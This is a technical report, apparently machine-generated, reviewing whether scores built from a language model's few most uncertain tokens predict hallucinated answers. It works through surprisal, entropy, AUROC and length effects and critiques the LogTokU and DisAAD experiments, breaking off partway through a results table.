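# Do a Few Highly Uncertain Tokens Predict Wrong Answers from Language Models?

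## The hypothesis and the measures used to test it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its answers one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the spread of those probabilities shows how uncertain the model is at that point. Language models also produce fluent but false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. A fairly natural idea is to treat high uncertainty as a warning that the answer may be wrong. This takes little extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities as it writes the answer, whereas many rival methods ask the model the same question five or ten times and check whether the answers agree.

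An answer can run to thousands of tokens, and a detector has to reduce their probabilities to one score, most simply by averaging them. Several researchers hold instead that a few highly uncertain tokens carry most of the information about whether the answer is wrong, so a detector can ignore the rest. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) describes the intuition that one "spike" of uncertainty often indicates a hallucination, even when the model generated everything else with confidence.

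### Surprisal and token entropy

Before producing each token, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The model then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each probability distribution therefore depends on the tokens before it.

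*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which LLaMA-2 has to name a president. The most probable first name, "Barack", has a probability of only 0.377.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token it generated. With natural logarithms, "Barack" has a surprisal of 0.98. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. In psycholinguistics, Hale proposed in 2001 that people find a word harder to process in proportion to its surprisal, and Levy extended the theory in 2008, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026).

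Token entropy takes in the whole distribution, including the tokens that the model did not pick. It is the average surprisal of all possible next tokens, each weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p ln p

If one token has probability 0.9 and two others have 0.05 each, the entropy is 0.39. If four tokens have 0.25 each, it is 1.39. Entropy is a property of a position in the text, not of a word, as *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly. The same word can have quite different entropies at two places in one answer.

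The two measures can differ sharply at the same token. Suppose one candidate has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each. The entropy is only 0.17 whichever candidate is chosen, but if sampling draws one of the unlikely ones, the surprisal is 4.6. *Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens* (2024) uses such positions to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. Under greedy decoding, surprisal can never exceed entropy, because entropy is an average of the candidates' surprisals and greedy decoding always picks the candidate with the smallest.

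Neither measure directly assesses whether an answer is true. A token can be highly uncertain because the model lacks the answer or because there are several good ones. In Ma and colleagues' example, many presidents' names would have been correct, so the probability was split among them.

According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek show outside users the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so researchers using these services have to approximate the entropy. *EAGer* (2025) calls this kind of approximation "top-K token entropy", where K is the number of candidate next tokens, but in this report K always means the number of generated tokens that a score keeps.

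### Scores for a whole response

Suppose a model writes a five-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.2 and 0.99. Their surprisals are 0.11, 0.22, 0.05, 1.61 and 0.01. The usual scores for this answer are as follows.

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of surprisal | 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.05 + 1.61 + 0.01 | 2.00 |
| Whole-response mean | 2.00 ÷ 5 | 0.40 |
| Minimum token probability | the lowest of the five | 0.20 |
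| Top-K score, K = 1 | the highest surprisal | 1.61 |
| Top-K score, K = 2 | (1.61 + 0.22) ÷ 2 | 0.92 |

The sum is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer, and it tends to grow as answers get longer. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the whole-response mean. Perplexity, which is common in this literature, is the exponential of mean surprisal (here 1.49), so it ranks answers in the same order as the mean.

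A low minimum token probability means high uncertainty, whereas the other measures rise with uncertainty. *Functional Entropy* (2026) explains that a single low-confidence token may be enough to make an answer unreliable. The negative logarithm of the minimum probability is the top-K score with K = 1. When K equals the number of tokens in the answer, the top-K score is the whole-response mean. K can be a fixed number or a share of the response. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 20% of the tokens.

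All of these measures except minimum token probability can be computed from entropy just as well as from surprisal. With K = 1, the result is peak entropy, the highest entropy at any position.

Papers name these measures inconsistently. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, call the sum of surprisal "predictive entropy", whereas *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses that term for a quantity estimated from ten sampled answers. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) takes the probability of the most likely token at each position and calls the lowest of these "minimum confidence". This equals minimum token probability under greedy decoding, but not necessarily under sampling.

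An early argument against averaging comes from machine translation. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, pointed out that two words with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average as two words with 0.5 and 0.5, although the translations may differ in quality. Averaging surprisals instead of probabilities does separate the two pairs. Mean surprisal is 1.20 for the uneven pair and 0.69 for the even one, because the logarithm gives very unlikely tokens a large surprisal. In the five-token answer above, one token supplies 80% of the sum. Uncertain tokens therefore already contribute most to the whole-response mean, and the dispute is about whether a score should emphasise them further.

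### AUROC and AUPR

To find out whether a score predicts errors, researchers collect answers, grade each one right or wrong, and check whether the wrong ones tend to have the higher uncertainty. Take six answers, from most to least uncertain:

| Answer | Uncertainty score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | wrong |
| B | 0.9 | right |
| C | 0.7 | wrong |
| D | 0.4 | right |
| E | 0.3 | right |
| F | 0.1 | right |

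AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. The two wrong answers, A and C, and the four right ones make eight pairs. A scores higher than all four right answers and C scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. It would be 1 if every wrong answer scored higher than every right one, and 0.5 if the scores were no better than chance at telling them apart. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so mean surprisal and perplexity, which rank answers identically, always have the same AUROC.

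AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. To trace the curve, the detector flags answers one at a time from the top of the list. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers flagged so far. Precision is 1 when the detector flags A and 2/3 when it flags C. The average of these, 0.83, is a standard estimate of the area. A useless score would get about 0.33 here, because a third of the answers are wrong.

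That baseline makes AUPR easy to misread. Suppose the task is to detect the *right* answers, starting from the bottom of the same list. The AUPR is now 0.95, against a baseline of 0.67, even though each answer's score is the same as before. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Cui and colleagues tested a method that measures how similar GPT-4's repeated answers are. Its AUROC was 0.473, slightly worse than chance, but its AUPR was 0.911, presumably because the class they were detecting made up the great majority of answers. AUPR can be used to compare two scores on the same answers, but it is unreliable for comparisons across datasets.

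Both measures also depend on how answers are graded. Ma and colleagues first counted an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer, scored automatically by BLEURT, was high enough. With LLaMA-2 13B, their entropy-based score then had an AUROC of 0.725. The AUROC fell to 0.590 when they used another language model as the judge. This drop is larger than many of the differences between rival scores in this literature.

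### Three claims in one

The hypothesis bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

Concentration is the claim that most of the uncertainty is in a small share of the tokens. Testing it doesn't require grading any answers. Wang and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B work through competition mathematics problems and computed the entropy of more than a million tokens. About half (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often connecting words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose", while the low-entropy ones tended to finish a word or a mathematical expression. Concentration therefore seems well supported, at least for long mathematical reasoning.

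Discrimination is the claim that the uncertain tokens separate wrong answers from right ones. Testing it requires graded answers, and it could fail even where concentration holds. If a model is mostly uncertain about how to phrase things, its most uncertain tokens will look much the same in right and wrong answers. Duan and colleagues give some reason to worry about this. They found that tokens with little bearing on an answer's meaning together accounted for most of its uncertainty. In their example answer, "density of an object", the extremely uncertain token is "of".

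Sufficiency is the claim that a score using only the most uncertain tokens predicts wrong answers as well as, or better than, a score using all of them. Testing it requires comparing a top-K score with the whole-response mean on the same answers and token uncertainties. A good AUROC for the top-K score is not enough, since the mean might have done better. *REWIND* (2026) compares three entropy scores as predictors of wrong answers on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems: the peak, the largest jump from one token to the next, and the mean over the response. The mean did best, with an AUROC of 0.746. This is evidence against keeping only the single most uncertain token, but it doesn't show how a score that kept the top tenth or fifth would have done.

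One can accept discrimination and reject sufficiency, as Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) roughly do in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. They argue that the mean discards useful information about the shape of the entropy distribution, especially its upper tail. But their detector combines the maximum entropy with the mean, so a spike adds to the evidence from the remaining tokens.

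### Where the idea came from

In 2020, Fomicheva and colleagues suspected that averaging log-probabilities over a sentence loses information, so they also measured how much the values vary within it. In 2023, Duan and colleagues gave more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning. Work in late 2024 studied "critical" and "forking" tokens, single tokens that can determine the outcome of a piece of reasoning. Ma and colleagues then proposed LogTokU, which measures token uncertainty from logits, and scored each response by averaging over its K least reliable tokens. Cui and colleagues adopted that top-K rule for DisAAD, which uses a small stand-in model to score a larger model's answers.

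Ma and colleagues say earlier work has pointed out that the reliability of a response depends mainly on a few critical tokens, citing *GTBench* (2024) by Duan, Zhang and colleagues and *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) by Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues. They cite *Shifting Attention to Relevance* and Lin, Liang and colleagues' *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) for the milder point that tokens differ in importance. Cui and colleagues justify their focus on the most uncertain tokens by citing *Shifting Attention to Relevance* and *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. These five works tested rather different things.

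| Cited work | Cited by | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, *Shifting Attention to Relevance* | both | Error prediction, by AUROC on question answering, with more weight on tokens relevant to the meaning |
| Lin and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Whether replacing one token can rescue a mathematical solution that is already wrong, and whether such tokens help in training |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Whether swapping one token changes the outcome of GPT-3.5's text |
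| Duan and colleagues, *GTBench* | Ma and colleagues | How well language models play games such as Connect-4 and Kuhn Poker |
| Wang and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Whether reinforcement learning still works when only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy drive the updates |

Only *Shifting Attention to Relevance* tested error prediction, and it weights tokens by relevance rather than uncertainty. Its findings about words like "of" make it an odd basis for a rule that selects the most uncertain tokens. The *GTBench* citation may simply be a mistake, since Jinhao Duan is first author of both papers. The reinforcement learning result is impressive. Training Qwen3-32B on a fifth of the tokens beat training it on all of them by 11 points on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. But a token can be useful for training without being a good predictor of error.

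The citations therefore give the hypothesis little support, so the case for it depends on experiments that score the same answers using different numbers of tokens. Ma's and Cui's papers each include such an experiment, but the two papers are not independent, since Huan Ma and Changqing Zhang co-wrote both. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that how to get from the uncertainty of individual tokens to the reliability of a whole answer is unsettled. In an appendix, they describe two hypothetical sentences, one in which the model is somewhat uncertain about every word and another in which it is extremely uncertain about one word and confident about the rest, and leave open which is more reliable.

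## How counting fewer tokens changes an uncertainty score

Suppose a model writes a 50-token response. It gives 47 of the tokens a probability of 0.99 (a surprisal of 0.01 each) and the other three a probability of 0.3 (a surprisal of 1.20 each). Now suppose the model pads the same answer with 150 more tokens, all with probability 0.99. The three uncertain tokens stay the same, but some of the uncertainty scores change a lot.

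| Score | 50 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of surprisal | 4.08 | 5.59 |
| Whole-response mean | 0.082 | 0.028 |
| Top-K score, K = 3 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Top-K score, K = 20% of the tokens | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.30 | 0.30 |

### Dilution

The whole-response mean falls by about two thirds because of dilution, in which many confident tokens lower an average that a few uncertain ones had raised. By this measure, the padded response looks safer than one in which every token has probability 0.97, whose mean surprisal is 0.030. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, call dilution the main fault of perplexity, since a long stretch of confident text can hide a short factual error. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, make a similar point about factual questions, where a model may be rightly confident about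 articles and other grammatical words, but its confidence about names matters more.

Keeping a fixed share of the tokens doesn't prevent dilution. In the 50-token response, the top 20% is ten tokens, so the score averages the three uncertain tokens with seven confident ones. In the 200-token response, the score averages the three uncertain tokens with 37 confident ones and falls from 0.37 to 0.10, a slightly steeper drop than the mean's. A rule like Cui and colleagues' 20% avoids dilution only if the number of uncertain tokens grows in proportion to the length of the response.

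The sum has a different fault, because the small surprisal of each confident token adds up over a long response. A response of 407 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a sum of 4.09, which makes it look slightly riskier than the 50-token response with three real points of uncertainty.

Dilution does not always change which answers a detector flags, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all responses have the same length, the sum and the mean rank them identically, and adding 150 tokens of probability 0.99 to each would not change the order. Dilution does harm when responses differ in length, or when the extra tokens vary in uncertainty and so add noise.

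### Harmless spikes

Padding left the top-3 score and the minimum token probability unchanged only because every added token had low uncertainty. Real text also contains uncertain tokens unrelated to any error. Qiao and colleagues give as examples a rare but correct name and a word that the model splits into tokens in an unusual way.

Suppose each token has a 1% chance of being a harmless spike in uncertainty, independently of the others. A response of T tokens then has a 1 − 0.99^T chance of containing at least one spike, which is 39% for 50 tokens and 87% for 200. If one spike is enough to make the minimum token probability low, most correct 200-token responses will be scored as uncertain, so the minimum becomes less reliable as responses get longer.

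A top-3 score is more robust because a single spike is only one of its three values. The chance of three or more harmless spikes, enough to fill all three places, is 1.4% in 50 tokens but 32% in 200, so a larger K only postpones the problem to longer responses. With a fixed share, the number of places grows with the expected number of spikes, so harmless spikes don't take up more of the score as the response gets longer. However, a fixed share is more vulnerable to dilution in long responses than a fixed K.

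Qiao and colleagues try to avoid this by scoring short spans instead of single tokens. Their method averages the token probabilities within each word, then averages each pair of neighbouring words, and takes the lowest pair average as the score. A lone word with probability 0.3 between two words at 0.99 scores 0.645, whereas two neighbouring words at 0.3 score 0.30. Assuming one token per word, the minimum token probability is 0.3 in both cases. The method therefore assumes that errors tend to make neighbouring words uncertain and that harmless spikes tend to be isolated. It would also partly smooth away an error confined to one word.

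### When discarding tokens helps

To make the trade-off more precise, suppose every response has T tokens. In right answers, the tokens' uncertainty scores are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation σ. In wrong answers, m of the tokens have scores that are δ higher on average, and the other tokens' scores are distributed as in right answers.

Averaging all T tokens gives a gap of mδ/T between wrong and right answers, and the random variation in that average is σ/√T. The separation between the two classes is the gap divided by the variation:

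mean of all tokens: mδ / (σ√T)

Averaging only the m affected tokens gives the full gap of δ, but there are fewer tokens to average out the noise, so the variation is σ/√m:

mean of the m affected tokens: δ√m / σ

The AUROC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With T = 128, m = 5 and δ = 0.5σ, the separation is 0.22 for the mean of all tokens and 1.12 for the mean of the five affected ones. Discarding the 123 uninformative tokens therefore raises the AUROC from about 0.56, only slightly better than chance, to about 0.79.

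The advantage reverses if the evidence is spread evenly across the tokens, because dropping most of them then discards most of the evidence. Suppose a wrong answer raises all 128 scores, but only by 0.1σ each. The whole-response mean then has an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.56 for an average over any five tokens chosen in advance.

The calculation for the five affected tokens assumes that they are already identified, whereas a top-K score just takes the largest scores. In a right answer, the largest five of 128 scores are about 2.1σ above average by chance. Raising five scores by 0.5σ in a wrong answer rarely moves them into the top five, which include only about 0.5 affected tokens on average. The rest are ordinary tokens with unusually high noise, which are just as common in right answers.

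The table gives AUROCs in this model for three values of δ, with T = 128 and m = 5. The figures for the five largest scores are approximate.

| Size of δ | Mean of all 128 | Five largest | Five affected tokens, if known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| σ | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 3σ | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Choosing the largest scores works slightly worse than averaging all of them when the shifts are small, but nearly as well as knowing the right tokens when the shifts are large. So the hypothesis requires both that a few tokens carry the evidence and that their scores stand out clearly from the ordinary variation among the others.

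Statisticians have studied almost the same problem in genetics, where a disease may affect a few of many thousands of genes. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, consider many scores, a small fraction of which have a raised average. They describe cases where the raised scores are too rare to move the overall mean detectably and too weak to move the maximum. In some of these cases, a method called higher criticism can still detect the raised scores by counting how many scores exceed each of many thresholds and comparing each count with the number expected from noise alone. In the rest, no method can do much better than chance.

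Their formula puts the boundary for 5 raised scores among 128 at a shift of about 1.3σ. The theory strictly applies only as N becomes very large, so this is a rough guide, but a shift of 0.5σ is well below the boundary. The AUROC of 0.79 in the first example therefore depends on outside knowledge of which tokens matter and can't be reached just by choosing K well.

Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, studied a related regression problem. They found that pooling everything is close to optimal when the number of real effects is at least about the square root of the total, and that looking for individually large effects is optimal when the number is below about the fourth root. Between these limits, both approaches can fail. If we apply the limits loosely to 128 tokens, they are about 11 and 3, so five affected tokens fall between them. For 10,000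 tokens, they are 100 and 10.

Real token scores don't fit the model perfectly. Surprisal is close to zero for most tokens and occasionally very large, so both informative and harmless spikes are more extreme than a normal distribution would predict. Tokens also aren't independent, since each one changes the probabilities of those after it. If a whole passage is uncertain for a harmless reason, such as an unfamiliar style, averaging its tokens removes less noise than the formulas suggest. The model doesn't establish which score is best on real answers, but it explains why the best score might vary from one task to another.

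### How response length distorts comparisons

So far every response in the signal model has had the same length, but in practice lengths vary. The sum rises with every token. A top-K score with a fixed K also tends to rise with length, because there are more tokens from which to pick the K largest scores. In the signal model, the five largest token scores in a right answer average about 2.1σ above the mean when there are 128 tokens, and about 2.6σ when there are 512.

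Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* that the whole-response mean still varies with response length, even though it divides by length. They fitted straight lines to uncertainty against length, and to answer quality against length, in translation, summarisation and mathematics. The table shows the slopes for the model Llama 3.1 8B, with lengths put on a common scale. A positive slope means the quantity rises with length.

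| Task | Sum of surprisal | Mean surprisal | Mean entropy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation (WMT14) | 0.445 | −0.076 | −0.113 | −0.027 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.418 | −0.109 | −0.098 | −0.277 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.142 | −0.261 | −0.283 | 0.062 |

The sum rises with length, while both means fall, probably in part because models assign higher probabilities to later tokens. Gupta and colleagues found that the average token probability in translations by FLAN-T5 Base, a small Google model, increased with position in the text.

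A length trend in the score can help or hurt, depending on the task. On GSM8K, longer solutions are more often wrong, probably because harder problems need more steps. The sum therefore predicts errors somewhat better because it rises with length, while the mean does somewhat worse because it falls. On XSum, quality rises slightly with length, so the mean should fall, but it falls much too steeply. In the translation example, the quality trend is not statistically significant, and any length trend in the score is noise.

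Gupta and colleagues saw the same effect when they used uncertainty scores to decide which of a small model's outputs to send to a larger model for a second attempt. In French–English translation, the sum tended to pick out long outputs and the mean short ones. Minimum token probability also picked out long ones, as the harmless-spike calculation would predict. The longest translations were often bad because the small model had started repeating itself. The sum and the minimum both did 2.8% better than random selection on this task, while the mean did 1% worse. On TriviaQA, the sum and the minimum did 13% worse than random, and the mean did 3.6% better. The minimum matched the sum on both tasks even though it uses only one token's probability, which suggests that their shared tendency to pick out long outputs contributed substantially to both results.

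A simple check is to use length as an uncertainty score. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, did this for function calls, the structured commands with which a model operates other software. They tested eight models and graded each call by comparing its structure with a correct one. Token count had an average AUROC of 0.58 on tasks that need one call, chosen from several functions, and 0.55 on tasks that need several calls. When they mixed the two kinds of task, it rose to 0.64, although the individual answers were the same. The AUROC of mean surprisal was 0.74 on each task alone but 0.71 on the mixture, whereas that of summed surprisal went from 0.76 on each to 0.77. These differences are small compared with the standard error for a single model, about 0.04 on the mixture, but they are in the direction one would expect if responses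 with several calls are longer and more often wrong. A researcher could make the sum look better or worse against the mean by changing the mix of tasks.

In these cases, length really is related to quality. But it can also be related to grading mistakes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) investigates this problem. Many studies grade answers automatically by how many words they share with a reference answer, and one such measure, ROUGE-L F1, penalises extra words. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "It is Paris" scores 0.50, while "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29. With a pass mark of 0.3, the grader marks the second answer wrong. The sum of surprisal also tends to be higher for the longer answer, so the sum seems to have predicted an error even though the answer was correct.

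Santilli and colleagues first worked out what grading mistakes do to AUROC in general. Suppose a fraction a of the answers that the grader marks right are really right, and a fraction b of those it marks wrong are really wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their formula simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

With a and b both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every score looks worse than it is, but their order stays the same. The formula no longer holds if the grader's mistakes are related to the score. A grader that tends to mark answers with high uncertainty scores wrong, regardless of whether they are, inflates the AUROC, and one with the opposite tendency lowers it. The size of this distortion differs between scores, so it can change which one ranks highest.

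The researchers then tested whether this happens in practice. Four models with about 7 billion parameters each (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) answered questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. They were told to reply in one brief but complete sentence. The researchers computed eight kinds of uncertainty score, including the probability of the whole sequence, perplexity and mean token entropy, and graded the answers in seven ways. They also had four people judge each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5.

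The choice of grader changed the ranking of the uncertainty scores. Perplexity and sequence probability, which ranks answers in the same order as the sum of surprisal, were among the scores whose relative performance changed most. The two length baselines, token count and character count, were competitive with real uncertainty scores when the grader measured word overlap or similarity between text embeddings, but came last when another language model judged the answers. The language-model judges agreed most closely with the human annotators, and their grades did not depend on length.

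This is strong evidence that some published comparisons between sums and means partly reflect the grader's bias. Santilli and colleagues did not test top-K scores, but a top-K score with a fixed K tends to rise with answer length, as the sum does, so a grader that penalises long answers would probably also make it look better than it is.

A better grader removes the false link between length and error but leaves any real one. Vashurin and colleagues propose correcting the uncertainty score instead. They fit a straight line that predicts the score from the response's length, then subtract the prediction from the actual score. For tasks where quality depends on length, they add the quality trend back, which requires some graded examples. They measured the benefit with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 if discarding the most uncertain answers improves average quality no more than discarding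 answers at random, and 1 if the score ranks the answers perfectly. On GSM8K the correction raised the ratio for perplexity from 0.30 to 0.38 with Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.25 to 0.36 with Gemma 2 9B. The ratio for the sum barely changed, going from 0.32 to 0.33 with Llama and staying at 0.30 with Gemma.

With both models, the sum predicted errors on GSM8K better than perplexity did before the correction and worse afterwards. Some of perplexity's gain presumably comes from the added quality trend, which itself uses length to predict error. But the sum received the same correction, so its initial lead seems to have come from how it handled length. A top-K score that beats the whole-response mean on responses of varying length could do so for the same reason.

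## Experiments that vary the number of tokens counted

The most direct test of whether a few tokens are enough is to change how many are averaged while keeping the responses and their token uncertainties fixed. Ma and colleagues did this with factual questions in an appendix, as did Cui and colleagues. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) did something similar with reasoning traces, the long texts in which a model works through a problem before giving its final answer. The three experiments support different choices of how many tokens to keep.

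### How LogTokU scores a response

Ma and colleagues designed LogTokU to distinguish a model that has learned several correct answers from one that is guessing. In their president example, "Barack" gets a probability of only 0.377 because the model also gives probability to other correct names, but a model that had learned no presidents' names could give its guess the same probability.

LogTokU therefore uses the logits instead. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities (0.88 and 0.12) as 30 and 28. Ma and colleagues consider this a loss of useful information, because they take larger logits to mean that the model received more evidence for those candidates in training.

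At each position, LogTokU takes the n candidate tokens with the largest logits and ignores the rest of the vocabulary as noise. It treats these logits, α₁ to αₙ, as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. Large parameters mean that the probabilities are well established, and small ones leave them vague. LogTokU then calculates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is the average entropy of the sets of probabilities that the Dirichlet distribution describes:

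AU = −Σ (αₖ/α₀) [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

Here α₀ is the sum of the n logits and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. AU is high when several candidates have similar logits. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is high when the logits are small:

EU = n / Σ (αₖ + 1)

The reliability of a token is 1/(AU × EU), and the reliability of a response is the average over its K least reliable tokens. A token gets a very low reliability only if both kinds of uncertainty are high. In Ma and colleagues' medical example, this happens when LLaMA-2 recommends the metal chromium to people with diabetes. A comma has high AU, since many other tokens could have followed, but low EU. "Barack" is similar, so LogTokU gives it a higher reliability than a guess with the same probability.

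The following table applies the formulas to the two pairs of logits above, with n = 2.

| Logits | Entropy of the softmax probabilities | AU | EU | AU × EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 18 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| 30 and 28 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.033 | 0.023 |

Entropy is the same in both cases, but LogTokU assigns lower uncertainty to the one with larger logits. AU is close to 0.69 here, the maximum for two candidates, even though softmax gives one of them 88% of the probability. LogTokU divides each logit by the sum, whereas softmax exponentiates the logits first, so a lead of 2 has a much larger effect. When the top logits are large and close together, AU barely varies, and the product depends mostly on their average size.

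It isn't obvious that the absolute size of a logit means anything, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. Ma and colleagues argue that training still pushes the top logits up, because each step raises the correct token's logit and lowers all the others by the same total amount. If the correct token is among the top n, the sum of the top n logits can't fall. However, their proof assumes that training can adjust each logit independently, whereas in a real model all the logits depend on shared weights. They also acknowledge that LogTokU won't work on models trained to copy another model's probabilities, because such training can rescale the logits. The argument makes the method plausible, but the case for it depends on the experiments.

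### LogTokU's results on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit false answers from models. Ma and colleagues asked six LLaMA models to answer concisely and computed AUROCs for three token scores: the log-probability of the generated token (surprisal with the sign reversed), entropy and LogTokU. They graded the answers once by BLEURT similarity and once by a language model's judgment.

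| Model | Log-probability, BLEURT | Entropy, BLEURT | LogTokU, BLEURT | Entropy, judge | LogTokU, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.614 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.553 | 0.591 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.684 | 0.725 | 0.798 | 0.590 | 0.619 |
| LLaMA2 70B | 0.664 | 0.691 | 0.718 | 0.563 | 0.567 |
| LLaMA3 3B | 0.667 | 0.686 | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.662 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.736 | 0.583 | 0.611 |
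| LLaMA3 70B | 0.612 | 0.640 | 0.697 | 0.553 | 0.610 |

LogTokU beats entropy for every model under both graders, but its average lead falls from 0.055 with BLEURT to 0.028 with the judge.

These results concern the choice of token score and don't test how many tokens to keep. In the appendix, Ma and colleagues vary K for LLaMA2 13B:

| Tokens kept | Log-probability | Entropy | LogTokU |
|---|---|---|---|
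| 1 | 0.499 | 0.566 | 0.657 |
| 5 | 0.507 | 0.559 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.738 |
| 15 | 0.628 | 0.675 | 0.780 |
| 20 | 0.663 | 0.706 | 0.796 |
| 25 | 0.684 | 0.725 | 0.798 |
| All | 0.661 | 0.688 | 0.691 |

The K = 25 row matches the main results for this model exactly, so the main comparison seems to use K = 25 for all three scores. K = 25 gave the best results of the values tested, and Ma and colleagues apparently chose it using the same answers on which they report the results. This would make all three scores look slightly better than they are.

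Keeping 25 tokens beats keeping all of them by 0.022 for log-probability, 0.038 for entropy and 0.107 for LogTokU. With all tokens, LogTokU leads entropy by only 0.003, so nearly all of its advantage over entropy on this model depends on discarding tokens.

But the table is evidence against the idea that a *few* tokens are enough. For all three scores, keeping one or five tokens is worse than keeping them all, and the single least probable token predicts wrong answers no better than chance. Log-probability and entropy need at least 20 tokens to beat the full set. AUROC was still rising at K = 25, the largest K tested apart from using all tokens, so the best K could be much higher.

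Ma and colleagues average 1/H, where H is the token entropy, so the entropy column doesn't quite test the whole-response mean. A token with an entropy of 2 contributes 0.5 to this average, while one with an entropy of 0.001 contributes 1,000. When all tokens count, the average mostly reflects the entropy of the most confident tokens, and a spike of uncertainty hardly affects it. A small K avoids this by leaving out the confident tokens, so some of the 0.038 gain may come from correcting an unusual average. LogTokU's reliability is also a reciprocal, but its values vary much less than 1/H. The log-probability column, where the gain is 0.022, does test the whole-response mean, because the average log-probability is the mean surprisal with the sign reversed.

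The sweep's results may also depend on its grader, BLEURT with a pass mark of 0.5. Santilli and colleagues did not test BLEURT, but they found that grades from other similarity measures, such as SentenceBERT, depend heavily on the pass mark, and that the best pass mark varies with the task and with how wordy the answers are. Ma and colleagues give judge-based results only for the comparison of token scores, not for the sweep over K. Grading with the judge halved LogTokU's lead over entropy, so it might also have changed the benefit of discarding tokens.

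### DisAAD and the sweep on BioASQ

LogTokU requires the model's logits, which companies rarely provide for closed models such as GPT-4. Cui and colleagues' method, DisAAD, instead runs the closed model's answer through a small open model. They first collect ten answers from the large model to each of 100 prompts. Half the prompts come from real chatbot conversations and half from the dataset used for testing. They then fine-tune LLaMA3-3B, the proxy, to imitate these answers. They also train a second network to distinguish the proxy's answers from the large model's, and train the proxy to make its answers harder for that network to distinguish.

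To score a new answer, DisAAD runs the question and answer through the proxy, which produces logits for the next token at each position. DisAAD calculates AU and EU from these logits as LogTokU does, but defines a token's reliability as −AU × EU instead of 1/(AU × EU). This keeps the tokens in the same order but gives very unreliable ones more weight in an average. The response's score is again the average reliability of its K least reliable tokens.

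Cui and colleagues tested different values of K on answers by LLaMA2-70B to questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. The questions have short factual answers, and a language model judged whether each response was correct. The log-probability, entropy and LogTokU scores use LLaMA2-70B's own outputs, while DisAAD uses the proxy's. The AUROCs were:

| Tokens kept | Log-probability | Entropy | LogTokU | DisAAD |
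|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5503 | 0.5849 | 0.5898 | 0.7046 |
| 5 | 0.5739 | 0.6045 | 0.6320 | 0.7105 |
| 10 | 0.5611 | 0.5907 | 0.6370 | 0.7038 |
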